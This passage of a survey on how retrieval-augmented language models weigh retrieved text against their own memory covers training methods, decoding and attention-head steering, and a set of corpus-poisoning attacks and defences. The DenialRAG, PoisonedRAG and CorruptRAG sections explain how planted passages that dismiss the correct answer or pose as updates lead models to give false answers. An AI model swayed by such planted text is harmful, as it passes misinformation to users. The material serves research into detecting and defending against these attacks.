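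### Hints are not retrieved pages

SCOPE uses short hints inside reasoning prompts, so researchers would have to show separately that the training works on retrieved pages. Some hints are presented as search snippets or sentences from retrieved documents, and SCOPE reduced the harm from these too. With "retrieved document" hints, Qwen lost 52.0% of its right answers before training and 24.7% after. But annotators wrote these hints rather than retrieving them with a search engine. A real page can include evidence, a date and a plausible explanation of why other sources are wrong.

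A model can also check many of the hints by working out the answer from the question. It needs only division to see that the pack of 24 is cheapest, but no calculation will give it a drug's maximum dose or the name of Venezuela's president. The trained Qwen sometimes failed even on questions it could calculate, as when it was asked to split a restaurant bill five ways and followed a false search snippet. The test also excluded questions whose answers depend on current news or prices, so it does not show how SCOPE affects a model with outdated memory.

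In the matched design, the correct and misleading hints for a question come from the same type of source and are worded with about equal confidence. This prevents the model from using the source as a shortcut, but it also gives the model no reason to learn that some sources deserve more trust than others. The model would need that skill when it has no memory of a subject, as with Germain's hot-dog championship. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models will not pick it up just by improving in general. In its tests, models were told that a named source had given a particular answer, and the source's reliability was varied separately from the answer's accuracy. Larger and newer models were better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but no better at judging sources. Models gave more weight to popular sources, but not to reliable ones.

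Sun and colleagues also tested their trained models on three other sets of 300 questions each, none with retrieved pages. SCOPE raised Llama's accuracy from 80.7% to 90.7% on mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, but misleading-only training had almost the same effect. On questions where a user states a wrong belief, SCOPE raised Qwen's accuracy from 48.2% to 52.5% and left Llama's unchanged at 44.0%.

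### Context-DPO: training for the opposite goal

DPO can also train a model to follow false passages. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted models to stay faithful to retrieved text and users' instructions, especially where a model's own knowledge is missing or outdated. To make sure a model was using the text, they trained it on passages that contradict well-known facts.

One question is who is head of state of the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. The passage falsely describes Moore as an American and Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The preferred response is Komšić, which follows the passage. The rejected response, which the researchers call "stubborn", is the correct answer, Charles III.

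On questions about a single altered fact, Llama-3-8B gave the passage's false answer 35.8% of the time before this training and 69.7% after, while true answers fell from 44.3% to 12.7%. The model had not forgotten the facts, since its scores on a truthfulness test without passages hardly changed. Bi and colleagues take those scores as evidence that the training does no harm, and recommend it as a standard step in developing models. But the test doesn't measure how the model responds when a search returns a false page, which is where the training makes the model less truthful.

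When the passage is false and Llama-3-8B's memory is right, CR-DPO thus prefers the response that Context-DPO rejects. The two methods agree when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. Context-DPO also has the reverse of the weakness found in training on misleading hints alone. Its preferred response follows the passage in every example, so the model never has to learn when to believe a passage.

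Context-DPO would suit a tool that answers questions about a company's own documents, and CR-DPO would suit one that searches the open web. A general assistant does both jobs with the same weights. Its developer could specify the desired behaviour in the prompt, but in *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 did not reliably follow instructions to use only the passage or only its own knowledge.

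## Steering inside the network: contrastive decoding and attention heads

A developer can also adjust how much a model relies on memory versus retrieved text while it is running. This requires no retraining and does not depend on the model following an instruction. Some methods change the scores used to pick each word, and others change the internal calculations that produce those scores.

### Combining two sets of scores

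A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A token that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. In the simplest setup, the model adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats the process.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which calculates the scores twice at each step, once with the passage in the input and once without it. It then combines them:

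combined score = (1 + *a*) × score with the passage − *a* × score without it

When *a* is 0, this is the model's ordinary output. A positive *a* favours the passage by raising the scores of words that the passage made more likely. A value between 0 and −1 gives a weighted average of the two scores, with more weight on memory as *a* falls. When *a* is −1, only the score without the passage is left, which gives the closed-book answer.

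Shi and colleagues wanted models to follow the passage. In their example, a LLaMA model read a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that the country had won two. They set *a* to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage conflicts with the model's memory. On passages with swapped names, like those of Longpre and colleagues, LLaMA 30B then gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. These answers are correct on this test, but they would be failures for a defence against misinformation.

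Jiang, Wu and colleagues examine the same formula in both directions in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). In one example, a model must name the capital of France after reading a passage that says it is Lyon. All four models they tested answered Paris without the passage and Lyon with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Paris scores 8 without the passage and 5 with it, while Lyon scores 2 without it and 7 with it.

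| Value of *a* | Paris | Lyon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | Lyon |
| 0 (ordinary output) | 5 | 7 | Lyon |
| −0.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | Tie |
| −0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Paris |
| −1 (closed-book) | 8 | 2 | Paris |

The answer flips at −0.25. In general, if Paris leads Lyon by *M* points without the passage and by *P* points with it, the flip comes at

*a* = *P* / (*M* − *P*)

Here *M* is 6 and *P* is −2, which gives −2/8. Whenever the two sources favour different answers, the flip falls between −1 and 0. If the passage were true and the memory false, the same scores would give the same flip, and lowering *a* would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

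### Why one fixed value does harm

A positive *a* can cause errors even when the passage and the model's memory agree. Suppose a passage correctly names Paris, which scores 9 with the passage and 8 without it. A stray word fragment scores 5 with the passage and −2 without it. When *a* is 1, Paris gets 18 − 8 = 10 and the fragment gets 10 + 2 = 12. The model writes the fragment because the subtraction penalises Paris for its high score without the passage.

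Jiang and colleagues saw errors of this kind at high settings. Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then went on copying the passage. The damage varies between models. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues found that setting *a* to 1 cut Mistral's accuracy on questions without a conflict from 75.9% to 22.9% but slightly improved two Llama 2 models.

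Values between −1 and 0 avoid this problem because a word that scores highest both with and without the passage also has the highest weighted average. But they can lower accuracy when the passage is right and memory is wrong. With Mistral, Jiang and colleagues found that lowering *a* from 0 to −0.25 raised accuracy from about 5% to 16% when only memory was right, but reduced it from 91% to 66% when only the passage was right. This change would raise overall accuracy in conflicts only if memory were right in more than about 70% of them, far above the 14% in the opening section's example. Llama 3 8B improved in both situations at this setting, probably because it stopped adding text after the answer, which the test marks as wrong.

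### Estimating the conflict first

Adaptive methods change the setting to suit each question or word. Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding (DCRD), which Zhou and colleagues propose, first predicts whether there is a conflict. It does this using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. A small classifier compares the attention on the passage with the attention on the answer so far. If it predicts no conflict, the model writes as usual; otherwise, the system applies context-aware decoding with a positive *a* that varies with the same attention measure.

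With Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right 84.7% of the time. DCRD raised accuracy from 78.1% to 87.3% on questions without a conflict and from 53.8% to 74.8% on questions with one. Replacing the classifier's predictions with random ones lowered overall accuracy from 81.1% to 71.5%. DCRD took 0.96 seconds per question, about twice as long as context-aware decoding with a fixed setting.

But the researchers created the conflicts by altering a fact in the passage, and they count the altered answer as correct. DCRD therefore makes a model more likely to repeat what a false page says. Much of the research still aims to make models follow the passage. *Accept or Repair* (October 2026) describes a method that keeps a model's first answer if the passage supports it and otherwise revises it with contrastive decoding, the general name for methods that compare two sets of scores.

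Jiang and colleagues let the sign of *a* vary, because reversing it at every conflict would also make the model reject true corrections. At each word, their system compares the probability of the model's top choice with the passage and without it. If the top choice is more probable with the passage, *a* is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it is between −1 and 0. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further *a* is from 0. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

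| Model | Only memory right: ordinary → adaptive | Only passage right: ordinary → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8% → 17.0% | 86.5% → 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% → 33.3% | 59.5% → 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% → 22.5% | 91.3% → 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% → 15.8% | 89.5% → 85.8% |

For the three models that lost accuracy when only the passage was right, the method improves accuracy overall if memory is right in more than about 13% to 20% of conflicts. It balances gains and losses much better than a fixed setting does, but all four models still gave up a correct memory in at least two thirds of cases. The method also lowered Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions, from 60.4% to 48.4% on real search queries with genuine passages.

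The researchers also tested how well different signals show which source is right. Checking whether the passage changed the model's top choice worked barely better than chance, because the top choice changes in both kinds of conflict. Comparing confidence worked better, even though Huang and colleagues found a weakness in confidence based on a passage.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) presents CK-PLUG, which adjusts the scores only at words where the passage makes the model less certain. The user can set how much the model relies on memory or the passage. In a test with false passages, Llama 3 8B gave the remembered answer in 43.5% of the responses that matched either source. Changing the setting could lower this share to 9.9% or raise it to 71.9%. An automatic mode chooses the setting based on the model's uncertainty with and without the passage. With ordinary retrieval, this mode changed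 Llama's accuracy only slightly, for example from 45.2% to 46.5% on search questions and from 86.4% to 86.1% on fact-checking.

### Memory heads and context heads

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model follows the retrieved text or what it learned in training. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. A head gives more weight to some earlier words than to others and passes information from them forward. When a passage names a false capital, one head may copy that city from the passage, while another uses the country's name to bring up the capital the model learned in training.

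In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B prompts containing false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London". For each of the model's 384 attention heads, they calculated how much its output added to the score for Warsaw and to the score for London. They called the heads that consistently favoured the remembered city memory heads, and those that consistently favoured the city in the prompt in-context heads. Fouilhé and colleagues later used the same kind of prompt on more models.

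Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of a single memory head by a negative number. Across almost 63,000 prompts, the share of answers that gave the false city rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that gave the remembered one fell from 43% to 4%. Steering toward the remembered city was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. They suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough to make a model rely on its memory, because models also store facts in other parts of each layer.

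The head also mainly promoted words related to geography, rather than controlling in general whether the model relied on memory or context. When the researchers applied the same adjustments to facts about other subjects, the model gave fewer remembered answers and fewer false ones, and more answers that matched neither.

### When a head switches roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. They built the six sets of questions now known as ParaConflict, which cover capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Each question has three versions. One has no false text, one begins with a false sentence, such as "The headquarters of Amazon are located in the city of Tokyo", and one develops the claim into a fluent paragraph.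 Fouilhé and colleagues later found that all 31 of their models were more likely to give the false answer after the paragraph than after the single sentence.

In Gemma 2B, switching off one attention head raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points when the prompt had a single false sentence, so the head had been steering the model towards its memory. When the prompt had a whole paragraph, switching off the same head lowered the probability of the false answer by 17 points and raised that of the remembered answer by 9, so it had been steering the model towards the context. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

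Adjustments that help separately can also interfere with each other when combined. Given false paragraphs, Gemma assigned the right answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A change to an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

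Their method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), is designed to avoid both problems. To steer towards memory, it works as follows:

1. Take four sample questions about capitals, each in all three versions. Strengthen and weaken each head in turn, and record how the probability of the right answer changes.
2. Discard any head whose adjustment makes the right answer less likely in any of the three versions. From the rest, select the five heads that help most when strengthened and the five that help most when weakened, or ten of each in larger models.
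3. Run the model on the user's prompt without changing anything, and save the selected heads' outputs.
4. Run it again on the same prompt. Add a multiple of the saved output to each head in the first group, and subtract one from each head in the second.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so they do not change as the adjustments take effect. These are the average scores for five of the six models:

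| Model | No false text | False sentence: ordinary → JuICE | False paragraph: ordinary → JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 78.1% | 11.3% → 75.3% | 0.2% → 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 25.9% → 82.5% | 0.2% → 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7% | 11.0% → 84.2% | 0.4% → 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 77.0% | 29.0% → 77.5% | 1.8% → 66.5% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 62.4% | 31.8% → 53.4% | 0.0% → 50.2% |

Several of these scores match or exceed the model's accuracy with no false text, so JuICE almost cancelled the effect of the false claims. Llama 3 could exceed its original score because JuICE also improved its answers without false text, mainly those about book authors. Prompting the models to ignore the paragraph and answer from memory brought none of them above about 25%. The second run also mattered, since adjusting the same heads in a single run gave Gemma only 52.7% with false paragraphs.

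Heads selected using capitals also worked for the other five subjects, unlike the single head that Yu and colleagues adjusted. But with paraphrased prompts, Llama 3's score dropped by about 14 points, to about 71%, with either kind of false text. The models were base models completing short, fixed sentences, so the results may not carry over to an assistant reading several long web pages.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, steer units smaller than attention heads. Their method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many separate features. SpARE identifies which features are linked to following the passage and which to relying on memory. Just before the model starts its answer, SpARE weakens one group and strengthens the other. It controlled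 the choice of source about 15% more accurately than contrastive decoding.

### Steering does not show which source is right

ParaConflict uses only false text to test steering towards memory, so it measures how often a model resists a false passage (*h*) but not how often it rejects a true one (*f*). JuICE does not check whether the text is true. If it overrode true passages as thoroughly as false ones, the model's accuracy would approach its closed-book accuracy.

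Zhao and colleagues could detect a conflict between the retrieved text and what a model learned in training from activity in its middle layers, but, as Pham and Tran warn, knowing that a conflict exists gives no reason to prefer either source. Li and colleagues accept this limit and argue that neither source is always the correct choice. Their method can also steer the model towards the retrieved text, using attention heads selected for that purpose, and they leave the choice to the user and the application.

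A complete defence would therefore need a separate way to judge the passage, such as the confidence comparisons and debates described earlier, or a rule that treats changeable facts differently from fixed ones. Once such a system selects the model's memory over the passage for a question with one short answer, it could return the closed-book answer. Steering is more useful for long answers, where a method such as CK-PLUG could correct a few words and still use the rest of the page.

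Contrastive decoding needs the model's scores for every possible next word, and adjusting heads or features needs access to the model's internal calculations. Neither is possible with commercial services that return only text, a limitation Jiang and colleagues note for their own method. A company can steer its own models, and anyone can steer a model with open weights, but steering adds computation for each word. JuICE also needs storage for the saved outputs, and its designers do not recommend it when speed is the priority.

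## DenialRAG: false passages that argue against the model's memory

Most of the false passages in the experiments so far state a wrong answer and never mention the right one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested passages that name the right answer and dismiss it, which gives the model a reason to distrust its memory.

### Five planted passages per question

DenialRAG builds on an earlier attack, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which TrustRAG's designers also used in their tests. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who runs OpenAI?" The attacker can add a few passages to the collection that the system searches, but cannot read the rest or query the model. To work, a passage must rank among the search program's best matches for the question and lead the model to give the false answer.

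The researchers planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the search program, the eight models gave the false answer to 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. GPT-4 gave the false answer to 97% of the Google search questions by automatic matching, and 92% when people checked the answers.

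The system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted ones usually filled the whole context. When it retrieved more, the extra passages were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when false passages outnumber those with the correct answer. It proposes CorruptRAG, which needs just one passage and presents the false answer as newer information. One passage is a more realistic limit for someone who, like Germain, controls a single web page.

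### Mentioning the right answer

DenialRAG's attacker also has one passage, of at most 100 words. Earlier single-passage attacks mostly avoided the right answer, since mentioning it might help the model recall it. Kortukov and colleagues had indeed found that models kept a remembered answer more often when it appeared in the document. In one of DenialRAG's examples, the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The passage mentions 23 but describes it as a common mistake.

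Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three sets: Google search questions, Bing search questions, and HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. The models received five passages, normally including the false one. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | States the false answer | Cites made-up authorities | Gives the model an instruction | Claims to be an update (CorruptRAG) | Dismisses the right answer (DenialRAG) |
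|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Dismissing the right answer worked better than only stating the false one on seven of the eight models. When the researchers removed the dismissal and left the rest of the attack unchanged, average success across four of the models fell from 75% to 58%. Success was 67% when the passage rejected the right answer without naming it, so naming the answer helped the attacker.

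GPT-5.5 was the exception. It resisted DenialRAG better than any other model, but CorruptRAG's claim of an update still succeeded against it 79% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check an explicit contradiction against what it learned in training, but that memory alone cannot show whether a fact has changed since. CorruptRAG thus exploits the weakness in sorting facts into fixed and changeable ones. Newer models were not always more resistant, as DenialRAG succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o.

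DenialRAG succeeded least often on Bing search questions, averaging 62%, compared with 71% and 72% on the other two sets. Adding genuine passages gave little protection. On Google search questions, DenialRAG still succeeded 93% of the time with Mistral and 83% with Llama when 19 of the 20 passages were genuine.

The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly from clean passages, which may include some that the models could not answer from memory. They counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the false answer, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. This could overstate these success rates for models that discuss the conflict.

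### Five defences against one passage

Zhurekbay and colleagues then tested five defences on six of the models. These are the success rates for DenialRAG, again averaged over the three sets:

| Model | No defence | Query paraphrase | Sceptical instructions | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
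| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

Query paraphrase rewords the question before the search, which helps only if the planted passage matches the original wording but not the new one. The search program compares meanings, so it usually found the passage anyway.

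Sceptical instructions, a form of vigilant prompting, depend on the model being able to recognise a false passage once it looks for one. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek could do this fairly well, but Mistral and Llama hardly could at all. With GPT-4o mini, the instructions cut the success rate to 26% for a passage that simply stated the false answer, but DenialRAG still succeeded 48% of the time.

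Against a single false passage, TrustRAG depended on checking it against the model's memory, and a passage that explains away the remembered answer can weaken that check. But TrustRAG did poorly even against a single PoisonedRAG passage, which succeeded on 47% of Google search questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The TrustRAG paper had reported 9% for that model on similar questions with one false passage. The difference may come from how each team set up the system, but operators should not count on the lower figure.

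RobustRAG was the most effective defense on average. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced this method, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, much like the majority vote in Pan and colleagues' study. It assumes that false passages are a minority, which this test guaranteed by allowing the attacker only one. Each of the five attacks succeeded 18% to 20% of the time on average with RobustRAG, compared with 53% to 76% without it. The wording of a false passage therefore mattered little once the model read it separately from the others. Against RobustRAG, DenialRAG succeeded most often on HotpotQA (31%), perhaps because an isolated passage often lacks one of the facts the question requires.

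Astute RAG depends on the model writing out a correct memory and then preferring it to the false passage. It reduced DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but much less with Mistral and GPT-5 mini, and hardly at all with DeepSeek. Small models may have had fewer correct memories to write out, but the results do not establish the reason.

The comparison measures only how often the attacker's answer appeared, not how much accuracy each defence loses on true passages. The 2024 paper did test RobustRAG without an attack, on a set of recent news questions, where it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG.

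### Noticing a contradiction without acting on it

Sceptical instructions can also fail after the model has recognised a problem. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) calls this the monitoring-control gap. The researchers told a DeepSeek model to look for contradictions among the retrieved passages, ignore suspicious information and reply "I don't know" when in doubt. On scientific claims and Google search questions, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell only from 34% to 24%, even though the model's reasoning showed that it had detected contradictions.

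That experiment alone is weak evidence because some of its numbers conflict. The paper also reports that the model replied "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions. Its scoring counts these replies as rejections, so they cannot overlap with the 24% scored as endorsements, but the two figures add up to 106%.

However, other studies found the same gap that Luo and colleagues found in Gemini and Qwen. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. They then asked nine models to judge whether the "treatment" worked, with "uncertain" as an option. Even with a sceptical prompt, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose more than 13 percentage points above its rate for the genuine trials. One model appeared to recognise that a SIM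 card was a strange treatment, but reasoned that the term might mean some flat, absorbable material.

Mo and colleagues also tried two remedies on two small models. They had another model flag implausible evidence, and they showed each model the answer it had given without the evidence. Both made the models slightly less certain, but the models still tended to answer in line with the trial evidence. This may be partly because the questions asked what the given studies showed, not whether the findings were true. Even so, a patient who asked about a treatment would still receive a confident summary of false evidence.

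Warnings work better when the system acts on them automatically. In another of Yu, Xing and colleagues' tests, the model first classified the retrieved passages as safe or dangerous. If it chose "dangerous", a second prompt left out the passages and asked the model to answer from memory. The endorsement rate fell to 10%, but this method requires an extra call to the model.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the writer

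Cordon-MAS goes further and never shows the retrieved text to the component that writes the answer. It divides the work among four components, which can all use the same language model:

1. An extractor reads the pages and turns them into short claims. A page that says research demonstrates that the herb coltsfoot supports sleep becomes "coltsfoot, supports, sleep", without the persuasive language around it.
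2. An auditor compares the claims and rejects the risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A writer answers from the approved claims alone, or the system declines.

The auditor calculates a risk score for each claim:

*R* = *I* × (1 − *S*)

Here *I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and *S* is the share of claims about the same subject from other pages that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with *R* above 0.65. Suppose a claim largely determines the answer, with *I* at 0.9. If no other page supports it, *R* is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If half of the other pages' claims about the subject agree with it, *R* is 0.45 and the claim passes.

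The standard auditor does not use the model's memory. It would probably block a lone hoax like Germain's, but it might also block the only page about a new shop.

With one false document per question, the endorsement rate averaged across five question sets was 27.5% for ordinary RAG, 26.0% for TrustRAG, 14.3% for RobustRAG and 2.1% for Cordon-MAS. TrustRAG blocked more questions when all the passages were clean (27%) than when one was false (12%).

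Cordon-MAS costs about 2.8 times as much as ordinary RAG and takes 2.2 times as long. With no attack, it declined to answer 40% of questions. On the three question sets for which the researchers also measured correctness, it answered about 56% of all questions correctly and 3% wrongly, while ordinary RAG answered 60% correctly and 19% wrongly. The rest were partly correct or, for Cordon-MAS, declined. This trade-off may suit medical questions better than everyday searches.

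The endorsement rate is also not always low. On scientific claims, it was 2.0% in the main test but 26.5% in a larger sample. The auditor checks whether documents agree, and an attacker with several pages can supply that agreement. When false documents supported one another, 70% of their claims passed the audit.

Memory helped here because an attacker who controls every retrieved page still does not control what the model learned in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues added a check that each claim was plausible given what the model had learned. On scientific claims, this cut the success rate of mutually supporting false documents from 46.9% to 26.5%. When the system with this check was given five documents that presented a false answer as a correction, the attack succeeded on 26% of scientific claims but on none of the Google search questions, where the model had probably learned more of the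 answers.

### Layers that fail together

Single defences have limits, so *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, July 2026) combines three. The first screens each document for suspicious features, the second ranks the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third takes a vote among Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. Against the original PoisonedRAG passages, the system reduced the attack's success rate on Google search questions from 79% to 1%.

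Almost all of that improvement came from the first layer, which detected one formatting feature of the PoisonedRAG passages. When the researchers changed the formatting but not the false text, the first layer missed all 500 passages. The new format made the attack weaker against an undefended system, but it still succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 62% against all three layers. On HotpotQA, the rates were 86% without the defence and 85% with it.

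The other two layers failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. The second layer treats agreement among passages as a sign of trustworthiness, so several false passages with the same claim can outrank a true one. If the models in the third layer disagree, the system discards the least trusted passage, which may be the only true one, and tries again. Even with no false passages, this step discarded a genuine document for 11 of 100 questions.

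The models came from three companies, but their errors were not independent because they all read the same text. The next table shows results on Google search questions after the first layer had failed, with agreement measured from 0 to 1.

| False passages out of five | Attack success rate | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
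| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading passages in isolation, as RobustRAG does, provides more independence than adding models from different companies. Closed-book answers would also add independence, because the models would give them before reading any planted text.

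All of these defences look for false claims, so they cannot catch a passage in which every statement is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues found that true statements, selected and arranged to suggest a connection they did not establish, led 12 of 14 models to accept more than 65% of the targeted rumours.
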